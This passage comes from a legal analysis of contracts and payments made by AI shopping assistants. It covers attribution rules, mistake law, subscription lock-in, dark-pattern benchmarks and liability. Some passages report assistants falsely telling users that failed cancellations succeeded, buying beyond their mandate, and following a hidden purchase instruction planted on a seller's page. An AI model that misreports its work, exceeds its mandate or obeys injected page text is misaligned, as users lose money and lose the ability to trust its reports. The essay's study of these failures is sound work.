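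Another part of section 10 looks more promising. The comment describes a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own computer system changes the number to 1,000. An assistant that orders 100 mugs when the user asked for one has done the same thing. If the buyer and seller had agreed on a security procedure to detect such changes, and the seller failed to follow it, a buyer who did follow it can avoid the order, provided the procedure would have revealed the change. A signed mandate could arguably serve as such a procedure. If so, a shop that agreed to check mandates but shipped 100 mugs against a mandate for one could not hold the user to the order.

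Without an agreed procedure, the user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which the parties cannot exclude by contract in these cases. Stern and Greenwood give the American test for a mistake by one party, from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other party must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (grossly unfair).

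The paper illustrates the test with an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who is due at a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel ordinarily has no reason to suspect a mistake, but it does if the assistant leaves a note saying that the guest is coming for the conference in Texas. The seller of the headphones received no such clue, so the user would struggle to meet the test. The seller of the 100 mugs might have reason to know of the mistake if the order came from a household account that normally buys one of each item.

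The user may also bear the risk. Stern and Greenwood ask whether assistants are so well known to disobey instructions that anyone who uses one accepts that risk. Visa's tests, in which assistants often bought something that didn't match the request, would help a shop argue this. But such a rule would let shops keep the benefit of nearly every mistake, including those they could easily have caught.

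### The international model rules

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The law, published with a guide to its provisions (UNCITRAL, 2025), covers programs whose output is not fully predictable as well as those that follow fixed rules, so it fits language models better than the older statutes do.

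Article 5 stops a court from rejecting a contract only because no person reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes the system's action under whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to the guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters and who benefited.

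A shopping assistant's purchase could be attributed to the provider, which controls how the model works, or to the user, who sets the limits and receives the goods. The guide distinguishes the person using a system from the company that operates it as a service, so the purchase would most naturally be attributed to the user. Under Article 7, a person also cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Attribution to the user does not affect any claims the user may have against the provider.

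Unexpected outcomes fall under article 8, which countries may choose to leave out. It starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. The other party then loses the right to rely on the action if two conditions hold. The person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the person did not expect it. Applied to a consumer's assistant, the article would work roughly like this:

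| Purchase | Could the user reasonably have expected it? | Should the seller have known that the user didn't? | Can the seller rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones on final sale, $49 | Arguably, since it was within the limits | No | Yes |
| Shirt the user said not to buy, $24 | Probably not | Only if it could see the instruction | Usually |
| 100 mugs instead of one | No | Perhaps, from the quantity | Perhaps not |

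Most of these cases depend on what the seller knew, so users benefit when sellers can see their mandates. A shop that received a mandate limited to searching could hardly claim that it expected the user to buy the shirt. The benefit is smaller if the parties have agreed otherwise, because their agreement overrides article 8, and a shop could try to put the whole risk on the user in its terms. UNCITRAL designed the law mainly for trade and left consumer protection to other legislation.

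The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted rules on consumers' use of digital assistants on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are proposals and do not bind anyone. They separate the contract by which a consumer obtains the assistant from the contract the consumer makes with its help, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*.

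This separation allows the rules to put duties on the provider without making it a party to the purchase. Under article 6, the provider must keep the consumer in control by having the assistant either ask for confirmation or allow time to object, unless the consumer opts out entirely. Either would give the user a chance to stop the headphone purchase. The provider would also have to warn users about problematic sellers it learns of. Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the consumer's, so the consumer is not automatically responsible for everything the assistant does.

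Contract terms may eventually matter more than either text. The European Law Institute is drafting model terms on automated contracting and digital assistants with UNCITRAL, in a project that runs until March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). Shops and providers could adopt these terms without waiting for legislation.

### English law

English law has no counterpart to UETA's rules on electronic agents, so a court would start from the general law of contract. The Court of Appeal applied that law to a contract made through a machine in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), where a driver took a ticket from an automatic barrier at a car park. Nobody argued that the lack of an employee prevented a contract. The court held that the car park could not rely on a condition excluding liability for injury, because it had not done enough to draw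 the driver's attention to the condition. Lord Denning added that the car park had made its offer through the machine, and that the driver had accepted before he received the terms printed on the ticket.

In a 2007 tax case about insurance software, the High Court accepted that an automated system could make contracts for the companies that used it, although it could not be their agent, because only a person with a mind can be one. An English court would probably treat a consumer's assistant the same way, as a tool the consumer used to place the order. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that smart legal contracts, in which computer code carries out some or all of the obligations, needed no new statute because existing law could handle them.

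A user in England would have somewhat more protection against the terms. A person who signs a contract is normally bound even if they haven't read it, but a business that relies on unsigned terms must give reasonable notice of them, and it must do more to draw attention to an unusual or onerous one. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer. These protections apply whether the user or the assistant accepted the contract.

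Other English rules presuppose a human at the screen. The distance selling regulations require a trader to ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge, when placing an order, that they are obliged to pay. The order button on a website must therefore say something like "pay now", and the consumer is not bound if the trader gets this wrong. If an assistant presses a correctly labelled button, a court could count its click as the consumer's acknowledgement. The trader would then have complied, even though no person would have seen the warning. The electronic commerce regulations let a customer cancel a contract if the website gave them no way to identify and correct input errors. As with UETA, it is unclear how this applies to errors made by the customer's own program.

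English law on mistake offers the user little help. A party can escape a contract if the other side knew that party was mistaken about its terms. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller accidentally priced hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece, and the buyer could not hold him to the price because the buyer must have realised it was a mistake. The law is less settled when the other side did not know of the mistake but ought to have known. When both sides use programs, it is also unclear whose knowledge a court should examine.

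### *Quoine v B2C2*

Singapore's highest court faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it with its own program. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that traded there without human involvement. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had designed the program to use a fallback price when the exchange had too few orders to calculate one. He set the fallback at 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, which was about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin.

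In April 2017, an oversight at the exchange Quoine cut its trading program off from outside market data, which left the exchange short of orders. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its own terms made completed trades irreversible.

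B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the sales were void because the customers would never knowingly have agreed to such a price. To succeed, Quoine had to show that B2C2 had known of the customers' mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades when they took place.

The Court of Appeal, by four votes to one, looked to what the programmer, Boonen, knew. It asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, he had known that anyone who accepted his price would be acting under a mistake, and had meant to take advantage of it. The majority found that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the sales. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

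Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so in his view the court could set the sales aside. The majority's test protects traders who need to know that an automated deal will stand, while Mance's prevents a party from keeping an absurd gain just because no person was watching.

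The dissent is far more useful to a consumer whose assistant makes a mistake. Under the majority's test, the shop would almost never be treated as knowing of an error, however odd the order, because the people who wrote its checkout software knew nothing about this user. A reasonable shopkeeper, though, might well query an order for 100 mugs for one household. UNCITRAL's article 8 and the American test are closer to Mance's view, since both can take account of what the seller should have realised.

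The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result. A person had chosen the rule in advance, and the court could ask what he knew when he chose it. The trial judge expressly left open how the law should treat programs that might be said to have minds of their own. An assistant built on a language model might respond to the same request with a different purchase on another day. Nobody at the provider decided to buy the headphones, and the user decided only on the limits.

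Suppose a shop misplaces a decimal point and lists a $1,500 television at $15. The price is within the assistant's $50 limit, and the assistant buys the television while the user is asleep. No programmer chose that price, and neither the user nor the provider knew of the error. But the model may have noted in its record that the price looked wrong and bought anyway, as models did with weak evidence in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment. If the court treats the note as the user's knowledge, it penalises a user who didn't know of the error. If it ignores the note, the user profits from an error that their assistant had spotted. The court can avoid both problems by asking what a reasonable buyer would have realised from the price, because it then doesn't have to decide who or what knew of the error.

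### The seller's program

Courts and tribunals have found it easier to decide cases about programs that sellers use to communicate with customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, so it did not decide whether a chatbot can make a contract.

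*Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (McDermott Will & Emery, 2024) compares a company's chatbot to a vending machine or a parking meter, and argues that the chatbot can bind the company if customers reasonably understand it to be an authorised way of dealing with the company. The same reasoning would bind a consumer whose assistant shops through their account, because the seller has good reason to think that the order is the consumer's. The comparison between companies and consumers is imperfect, though, because a company chooses its chatbot's task, tests it and can correct its answers, while most consumers can't inspect the model they use, and their provider may change it overnight.

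### The argument that the user is bound

A ruling on a consumer's own assistant would be the best guide, but Patel's article of April 2026 cites none, and Stern and Greenwood describe the effect of UETA's error rules on such assistants as largely untested. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned access to a website, not the formation of a sale. For now, the seller's case has to rest on general rules, and it has five premises:

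1. There was an order, and the seller accepted it.
2. The law treats the assistant's order as the user's act.
3. A reasonable seller would have understood that act as agreement to buy.
4. The agreement covered the seller's terms, including those that no person opened.
5. No rule on mistake, unfairness or consumer protection releases the user.

If all five are true, the user owes the $49 and cannot return the headphones.

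Once the headphones have shipped, there is little doubt that an order was placed and that the shop accepted it. A shop whose terms forbid automated buyers might deny accepting an order from one, but it won't make that argument if it wants the money.

The case for attributing the purchase to the user is also fairly strong, because the user chose the assistant, gave it a card and set limits that the purchase met. The user's best reply is that headphones are not household goods, so the assistant exceeded its mandate. That reply helps only if the court applies agency law, and even then the user might be liable under apparent authority.

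How a reasonable seller would understand an order depends on what the seller can see. An order with a valid card and a delivery address looks like any other customer's. If the assistant identifies itself and presents a mandate for household goods, the seller has some reason to question whether the mandate covers headphones. Sellers who ask for better information about assistants are therefore less able to claim they did not know an assistant had exceeded its authority.

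The seller's case is weakest on the terms that nobody opened. American courts generally hold people to online terms they agreed to without reading, provided the page gave reasonable notice of the terms and the person clearly signalled agreement. The example in the comment to UETA's section 14 is likewise a woman who clicks "I agree" after having a chance to see the conditions. A user whose assistant clicks has no such chance at the time. Patel thinks the user's absence from the page showing the terms strengthens the claim that the contract is procedurally unconscionable, meaning that it was formed unfairly.

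The seller could reply that the assistant received the notice, since the law usually treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns in the course of their work. But this rule applies to agents, not to tools. The seller would like to call the assistant an agent when the user complains of never having seen the terms, and a tool when the user complains that it exceeded its authority. A court that accepted both descriptions would deny the user both objections.

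Someone who sends a program to shop for them knows that shops have terms, and can't reasonably expect to buy without any. The user should therefore be bound by the terms one would expect in such a sale, and by any displayed prominently beside the product. This reasoning isn't enough to bind the user to an unexpected term behind a link. The assistant may have opened the link and processed every word, which few human shoppers do, but that protects the user only if the assistant can recognise a bad term and stops to ask about it.

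By this standard, the final-sale condition probably binds the user if it appeared next to the price of the headphones, but probably not if it appeared only deep in the linked terms. The same standard applies to the later price of the internet plan. A seller who displayed the $1 price prominently but disclosed the later price only on a linked page would have trouble showing that the user agreed to it.

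The user is unlikely to get out of the headphone purchase on other grounds. Arguing mistake would probably fail because the seller had no reason to know of one. Unconscionability usually requires unfair terms as well as an unfair process, and Patel points out that standard terms don't become more one-sided because a program accepted them. Selling $49 headphones as a final sale is common. A user in Europe may still have a statutory right to cancel, but an American user without that right would most likely have to keep the headphones.

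## Commitments that continue after the purchase

The headphones cost the user $49 once. The internet plan costs $1 for the first month and $45 a month for the next 23, and the user has no right to leave early. By accepting the $1 offer, which was far below its $50 limit, the assistant committed the user to paying $1,036.

### Forms of lock-in

Lock-in is a continuing cost or restriction that the user cannot leave without loss. One purchase can combine several forms:

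| Form | How it holds the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | The charges continue unless the user cancels in time | A free streaming trial that becomes $15 a month |
| Minimum term | The user owes payments until a fixed date | The internet plan |
| Final sale | The seller won't take the goods back, so the user can recover only their resale value | The headphones |
| Exit fee | The user can leave early but has to pay for it | A phone contract with a $200 charge for early cancellation |
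| Credit | The user owes instalments after receiving the goods | A laptop for $48 today and 11 more payments of $48 |
| Stored payment method | The seller can charge the same card again | A shop that saves the card for later orders |

The laptop costs $576, although no single payment exceeds $50.

Automatic renewal is a mild form of lock-in if the user can cancel with one click. It is more serious when missing the cancellation deadline costs a full year's payment, or when the company makes cancelling difficult. A stored payment method lets the seller collect money without asking again, though it creates no debt by itself. Blocking the card stops the payments but doesn't cancel the debt, so the internet company could still demand the remaining $1,035.

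Lock-in can harm a user even when the price is good. The internet plan averages about $43 a month over two years, which may be the cheapest connection in the area, but it becomes a problem if the user moves house or finds a better offer after six months. By contrast, a user who pays $49 for headphones that another shop sells for $30 loses $19 once, at the time of purchase.

A continuing commitment also differs from an unauthorised charge, which is money the user never agreed to pay. If the internet company takes $60 one month instead of the contract's $45, the user can dispute the extra $15 with the card issuer. But if the contract binds the user, disputing the $45 won't remove the debt.

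### Calculating the commitment

The $50 limit doesn't catch the internet plan at any point. The first payment is $1, and each later one is $45. The company also starts the later charges itself, so the assistant's software may never check them. To compare the plan with the limit, the assistant has to add up everything the user will owe before they can leave:

C = p₀ + (p₁ + … + pₙ) + f

Here C is the commitment, p₀ is the first payment, p₁ to pₙ are the later payments due before the earliest exit, and f is the fee for leaving at that point. For the internet plan, C = 1 + (23 × 45) + 0 = $1,036, which is more than twenty times the limit.

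The result depends on the exit terms as well as the prices. If the user could leave after the first month for a $250 fee, the commitment would fall to $251, and with no fee it would be $1. If a contract has several exits with different fees, the assistant should calculate C for each and use the lowest.

The formula gives the least the user can pay, and a forgetful user will pay more. Suppose the plan renews monthly and the user can cancel at any time, but has only a one-in-five chance of remembering to do so before each $45 payment. The company will collect four payments on average, or $180. A limit on C would not block this plan, so the user needs a separate rule for automatic renewals.

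### What a mandate would need to include

The standard conditions in AP2, the protocol for signed mandates, do not cover renewals or contract length. Developers would have to add them, and shops would have to include the matching facts in the checkout record they sign. For the internet plan, a workable set might be:

| Fact in the shop's record | Internet plan | Condition in the user's mandate |
|---|---|---|
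| First payment | $1 | No more than $50 |
| Later payments | 23 payments of $45 | Ask if there are any |
| Earliest exit | End of month 24 | Ask if it is after the first paid period |
| Exit fee | None at that date | Ask if there is one |
| Renewal after the term | Not stated | Ask if the contract renews or the shop leaves this blank |
| Later use of the card | Monthly | Ask before allowing it |
| Total commitment | $1,036 | No more than $50 |

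The condition on total commitment alone would stop this plan. The wallet or another program should calculate that total from the other facts, because a shop that supplied its own total could enter $1. The condition on renewals catches contracts that a limit on the total misses. A single-use payment token limited to $1 would add some protection against later charges, but the user would still owe the money.

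All of this depends on shops stating their terms in a form that a program can check. Until they do, the assistant has to look for the terms on a page that may make them hard to find.

### How assistants respond to manipulative pages

A dark pattern is a page design that misleads or pressures people into doing something they didn't intend. Examples include a pre-ticked box for extra insurance, a false countdown and a cancellation process that takes six screens. Designers made these for human shoppers, but assistants use the same pages.

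In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a trap much like the internet plan. They built four websites, including a shop where a pop-up offers a free premium trial that later charges the stored card. The shopper can accept with one click on "continue", but to refuse has to open "more options" and choose "I don't want benefits". The same shop can add a warranty to the cart without telling the shopper.

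Researchers ran six web assistants through 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the assistants fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. In further tests with three of the assistants, the average was 51% with GPT-4o, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

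The low rates are less reassuring than they look, because an assistant that never reaches the checkout can't buy an unwanted warranty. In 66% of its runs, Agent-E avoided the pattern but also failed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such runs by the three weakest assistants and found that most had got stuck or stopped before the trap could work.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task contained one dark pattern that a careful shopper could avoid. On versions of the generated sites without the pattern, the six assistants completed almost every task and never made the unwanted choice. With the pattern, they made it in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for human participants. The rates on the generated sites varied by type:

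| Type of pattern | Assistants | People |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as hidden fees and preselected extras | 50–86% | 55% |
| False urgency | 50–88% | 23% |
| Obstruction, such as a difficult cancellation process | 86–100% | 44% |

People did about as badly as the best assistant on sneaking, so a user who shops by hand also risks hidden costs. The generated sites may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers studied an assistant's attempts and used them to make the patterns harder to avoid. But the assistants did little better on the copies of real sites, where they made the unwanted choice in 55% to 71% of attempts.

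Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models and longer reasoning led to more unwanted choices. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning, it dismissed a pop-up urging shoppers to buy a particular air fryer as "classic marketing". With 16,000 tokens, it closed the pop-up but later treated the advertisement as a sign that the air fryer might be good, and bought it. Across the tasks on generated websites, raising the model's limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased the rate of unwanted choices from 38% to 71%.

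Newer models seem to have reversed that trend. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in nine online marketplaces where exactly one product best met each request. Each marketplace had a plain version and one that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, preselected extras and scarcity messages. Across five model families, assistants bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts on the plain versions and 17.3% on the others. On the general shop with the sales techniques active, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it in 52% of attempts with little reasoning and 90% with more.

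Those failures are often milder than the ones in *DECEPTICON*, because an assistant that misses the best product may still buy a decent one. More reasoning also didn't help in much larger catalogues. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of attempts on the plain version. When the sales techniques were active, it failed in all 50 attempts and never looked beyond the first page.

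The technique closest to the internet plan is drip pricing, where the first price leaves out costs that appear later. Li and colleagues tested it alone by showing the price of a basic version in the search results and the price of the version the user needed only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts, always the drip-priced one. Sol bought the right product every time in the plain version of the test and 83% of the time with drip pricing. Preselected extras and scarcity messages each lowered Sol's score by 10 percentage points or less.

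Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, likewise found that preselected extras and urgency banners made little difference to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One likely reason is that Liu's simulated users told the assistant to take the cheapest option that met their requirements and to buy no extras they hadn't requested. In *DECEPTICON*, by contrast, a user might just ask for a bouquet, and the assistant had to work out that they didn't want the vase. A user can therefore gain something by ruling out extras in the mandate.

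The two studies used very different pages, though. A general warning in the prompt also helps less than a clear rule about what to buy. When Cuvin and colleagues described dark patterns to the models and told them to avoid such patterns, the rate of unwanted choices fell by only 12% on average. Using a second model to point out the suspicious parts of each page reduced the rate by 29%. In a smaller test by Ersoy and colleagues, the assistants still fell for 43% of the patterns even when given exact instructions for refusing a particular offer.

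Hidden terms seem to be a harder problem than false urgency. *SusBench* (2025) added dark patterns to 55 real consumer websites and tested five assistants and 29 people on them. Both groups were especially likely to accept preselected options and to miss tricky wording and hidden information, but they resisted more obvious pressure. A term that turns $1 into $1,036 is a form of hidden information.

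Asking the user to supervise helps only partly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people avoided hidden-information patterns in 20% of cases when they worked alone and 33% when they supervised an assistant. Supervision also narrowed their attention to the path the assistant had chosen. If that path shows only the $1 price, the user can approve the plan without seeing the rest of the terms.

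Checks before payment work better. Li and colleagues made the assistant write down the user's goal before browsing and verify its choice before buying. On a subset of the tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 12% to 67%. The check before buying could also include calculating the total commitment. The assistant would then have to look for the minimum term, because it can't calculate the total without it.

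### The European right to withdraw

If the assistant signs up anyway, the law may let the user withdraw. Whether the user can do so in time depends on who receives the notice and when the withdrawal period begins.

In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery, so the period would begin when the headphones arrived. The seller generally could not remove the right by calling the sale final.

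For services, the 14 days start when the parties make the contract. When an assistant signs a user up for an internet plan, there may be nothing to deliver, and the user may not notice the $1 charge. The first $45 charge comes about a month later, after the right to withdraw has expired. A user who notices in time can withdraw, but has to pay for the days of service used if they asked for it to start immediately.

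The company has to explain the right to withdraw before the consumer buys, and it has to confirm the contract in a lasting form, such as an email. If it fails to explain the right, the withdrawal period grows by up to 12 months. But the assistant reads the page before the sale and may also sort the user's email, so the user may not see either one. The directive was not written for this situation. It requires the company to inform the consumer, and a company that displayed the information correctly would argue that it had done so.

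Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell through a website or app have also had to provide a withdrawal function, a button clearly labelled with words such as "withdraw from contract here". The button stays available throughout the withdrawal period but does not extend the 14 days. The consumer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the company sends an acknowledgement with the date and time. A standard button should be easy for an assistant to find too.

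In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, an online learning platform, the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer has only one right to withdraw from a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, unless the company failed to make clear at the outset that payment would follow. In that case, a second right arises when the paid period starts. If an assistant accepted the trial and the company clearly told only the assistant about the payment, a user claiming the second right would have to argue that the company had not made this clear to them.

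### The British subscription rules

Britain already gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online contracts, and for services the period starts when the contract is made. New rules for subscriptions under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 are due to start on 1 January 2027. The government laid the detailed regulations before Parliament on 19 October 2026, and both Houses must approve them, according to Gowling WLG's *The Countdown Is On* (2026). Mondaq's *UK Subscription Contract Rules Now Start In January 2027* reports a government estimate that consumers spend about £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they no longer want.

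Before a customer signs up online, the company will have to show the amount and frequency of payments and the minimum total cost. Lewis Silkin's *Unsubscribe From Confusion?* (2026) explains that this information must appear within the purchase process and not behind a link. A person making the purchase would find it hard to miss, but when an assistant makes it, the user sees the information only if the assistant passes it on.

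The later notices are more useful to someone who delegates. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027* (2026), companies must generally send a reminder about every six months for weekly or monthly subscriptions. They must also send one before a free or discounted period ends and the price rises, and before a subscription renews for a year or more. Each reminder must be in writing and make its purpose immediately apparent.

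The rules also add a second chance to cancel, which Mondaq's *Subscription Contracts* describes as a new 14-day period that starts when a free or discounted trial ends, or when certain longer contracts renew. If the company doesn't give proper notice of the right, the period can last up to 12 months longer. A user whose assistant signed them up needs this second period because it starts around the time of the first full charge, rather than at a sign-up they never saw.

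The internet plan may not qualify, however. The regime covers contracts with automatic payments that the consumer can cancel, and it excludes utilities. Even if an internet connection doesn't count as a utility, a plan that the user can't cancel for 24 months fits that description poorly. The user could then cancel only in the first 14 days, under existing rules that still apply to excluded contracts. The new protections better suit a $1 trial that rolls over each month, even though that trial commits the user to far less.

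The rules apply only to contracts made on or after 1 January 2027, and Lewis Silkin notes that renewal after that date does not by itself bring an older subscription under them. Businesses get no grace period, but TLT's *DMCCA Subscriptions Regime* (2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority will focus at first on helping them comply.

A user who cancels outside the cooling-off periods can normally only stop the next renewal, whereas cancelling within one may bring a refund (Legal 500, *U.K.’s Subscription Contract Rules Take Effect On January 1, 2027*, 2026).

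### The United States after "click to cancel"

American federal law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel a purchase simply because they have changed their minds. In October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026), the court ruled largely on procedural grounds, because the FTC had not done a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects.

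The decision brought back a rule from 1973 that covers plans like a book-of-the-month club, where the seller ships each item unless the customer declines it. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) notes that the rule does not cover most automatic renewals or free trials that turn into paid plans. The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking the public whether it should write a new rule. It reported that complaints about such plans had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

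The main federal protection for now is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). An online seller that treats silence as agreement to further charges must disclose the important terms, get the consumer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Mondaq's *I'm Not Dead Yet* notes that the Act doesn't define "simple". The FTC has used the Act against Amazon over its Prime subscription and against Uber.

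The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) does not require sellers to remind users when a trial ends or give them a period in which to withdraw, so users' protection depends largely on the consent given at the start. If an assistant reads the terms and clicks "agree", the seller will say that it disclosed them and received consent. The user can reply that consent is informed only if the person who will pay has the information. That reply is stronger if the user set only a price limit than if they told the assistant to find a two-year internet plan. Even a user with a good argument may not get out of the contract quickly, because ROSCA relies on government enforcement and gives consumers no express right to sue.

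State and local rules fill some of the gaps. New York City announced its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode 2026, *click to cancel*). Rules that make cancellation easier help most with monthly renewals, but they do not by themselves end a 24-month commitment.

In all three places, notices sent after the sale go to the contact details the assistant entered. Users should therefore require the assistant to give an address they check themselves, and to forward any notice about a renewal or price increase without summarising it.

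### Whether the assistant can cancel for the user

Defenders of these assistants can reply that a program is better than a person at leaving contracts, because it can track every renewal date and complete a cancellation form however long it is. *Agentic AI and consumers* describes a hypothetical assistant that monitors its user's subscriptions, flags unused ones, looks for cheaper broadband, and cancels or switches once the user has approved.

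An assistant that can cancel contracts is a good answer to automatic renewal. If the $1 plan in the earlier example renews monthly, an assistant that reliably cancels before the second payment saves the forgetful user $180. This doesn't work during a minimum term, when neither the user nor the assistant has a right to cancel. An assistant that switched internet providers six months into a two-year contract would leave its user paying for two connections for the remaining year and a half.

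Assistants can also mishandle cancellations. Liu simulated 288 cancellations, some of them obstructed with guilt-inducing messages, exit surveys, discounts and offers to pause the subscription. Four of the 17 models accepted offers or pauses, but none did when the user had ruled them out in advance. In 184 of the 440 obstructed cancellations that failed, the assistant told the user it had succeeded.

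False reports of success made up 42% of the failures, not of all attempts, and the models tested run on a few processors at most and were not the strongest available. But falsely reporting a cancellation is worse than admitting that it failed, because the user stops checking while the charges continue. The user should count a subscription as cancelled only when the company confirms it, and the assistant should check the next card statement for another charge.

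The user may also come to depend on the assistant that keeps track of the contracts. The Competition and Markets Authority also uses "lock-in" to describe cases where users can't easily move their data, preferences or the assistant's memory to another provider. Someone who leaves an assistant that has signed them up for a dozen trials needs a list of the renewal dates, or they will start paying as each trial ends.

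An assistant that promises to cancel later should therefore plan the cancellation before it signs up. For a monthly plan, it can record the last day to cancel for free, check that the company will accept a cancellation from an assistant, and cancel immediately if doing so doesn't end the trial early. For the 24-month internet plan, it has nothing to schedule until the term is nearly over, so it has to ask the user before paying.

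## Who pays when the assistant buys the wrong thing

Suppose the user finds a $49 charge from the headphone seller on their statement and doesn't want the headphones. Contract law may bind them to the sale, but payment law decides whether their bank has to refund the money. That depends on how the charge came about, and at least four different events could have produced it:

- *Theft.* Someone took the user's unlocked phone, opened the assistant and had the headphones sent to another address.
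- *Manipulation.* The user asked the assistant to compare headphones, and the seller's page contained a hidden instruction to buy a pair, which the assistant followed.
- *Exceeding the mandate.* The user asked the assistant only to compare headphones, and it bought a pair without any outside interference.
- *Misunderstanding.* The user told the assistant to buy headphones for their phone for under $50, and it bought a pair with a plug that doesn't fit.

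The account statement shows the same merchant and amount whether the assistant misunderstood the user or exceeded its mandate. Even with the full history, it can be hard to tell which happened. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide, describes an assistant that books a connecting flight meeting every requirement the user stated, but with one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that the assistant had no authority to buy this ticket because a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The provider can answer that the assistant did what the user asked.

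### Debit cards in the United States

American law has separate rules for debit and credit cards. Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it (*Part 1005*, as reproduced by BankersOnline).

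The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning the card, code or other means of making the transfer. This exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, states that a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority. So if a user lends their brother a debit card to buy milk and he also buys headphones, the user is liable for both purchases.

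How these rules apply to an assistant is unclear, because they refer to a person. The regulation's definition, which Lexaris reproduces, covers human beings and organisations but not programs. On one reading, the user initiated the transfer with a tool, so nobody else did and the transfer can't be unauthorised. On another, the provider initiated it, but the exception applies because the provider is an organisation and the user gave it access to the card. On both readings, the user pays when the assistant exceeds or misunderstands its mandate. Telling the assistant not to buy makes no difference, because the notice has to reach the bank.

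A user who adds a card to a wallet such as OpenAI's supplies an access device, because the term includes any means a consumer may use to initiate a transfer. This holds even though the user could argue that they never furnished the card, since the wallet gives the assistant only a payment token.

Goodwin calls the question of whether the user or the bank pays "largely settled". In its view, users are responsible for payments made by anyone they give their credentials to, including an AI system, unless they have told the bank that they withdrew permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* is more cautious about authority, noting that courts have not yet applied agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Goodwin's confidence seems justified when an assistant exceeds its mandate, because both readings of the regulation lead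 to the same result.

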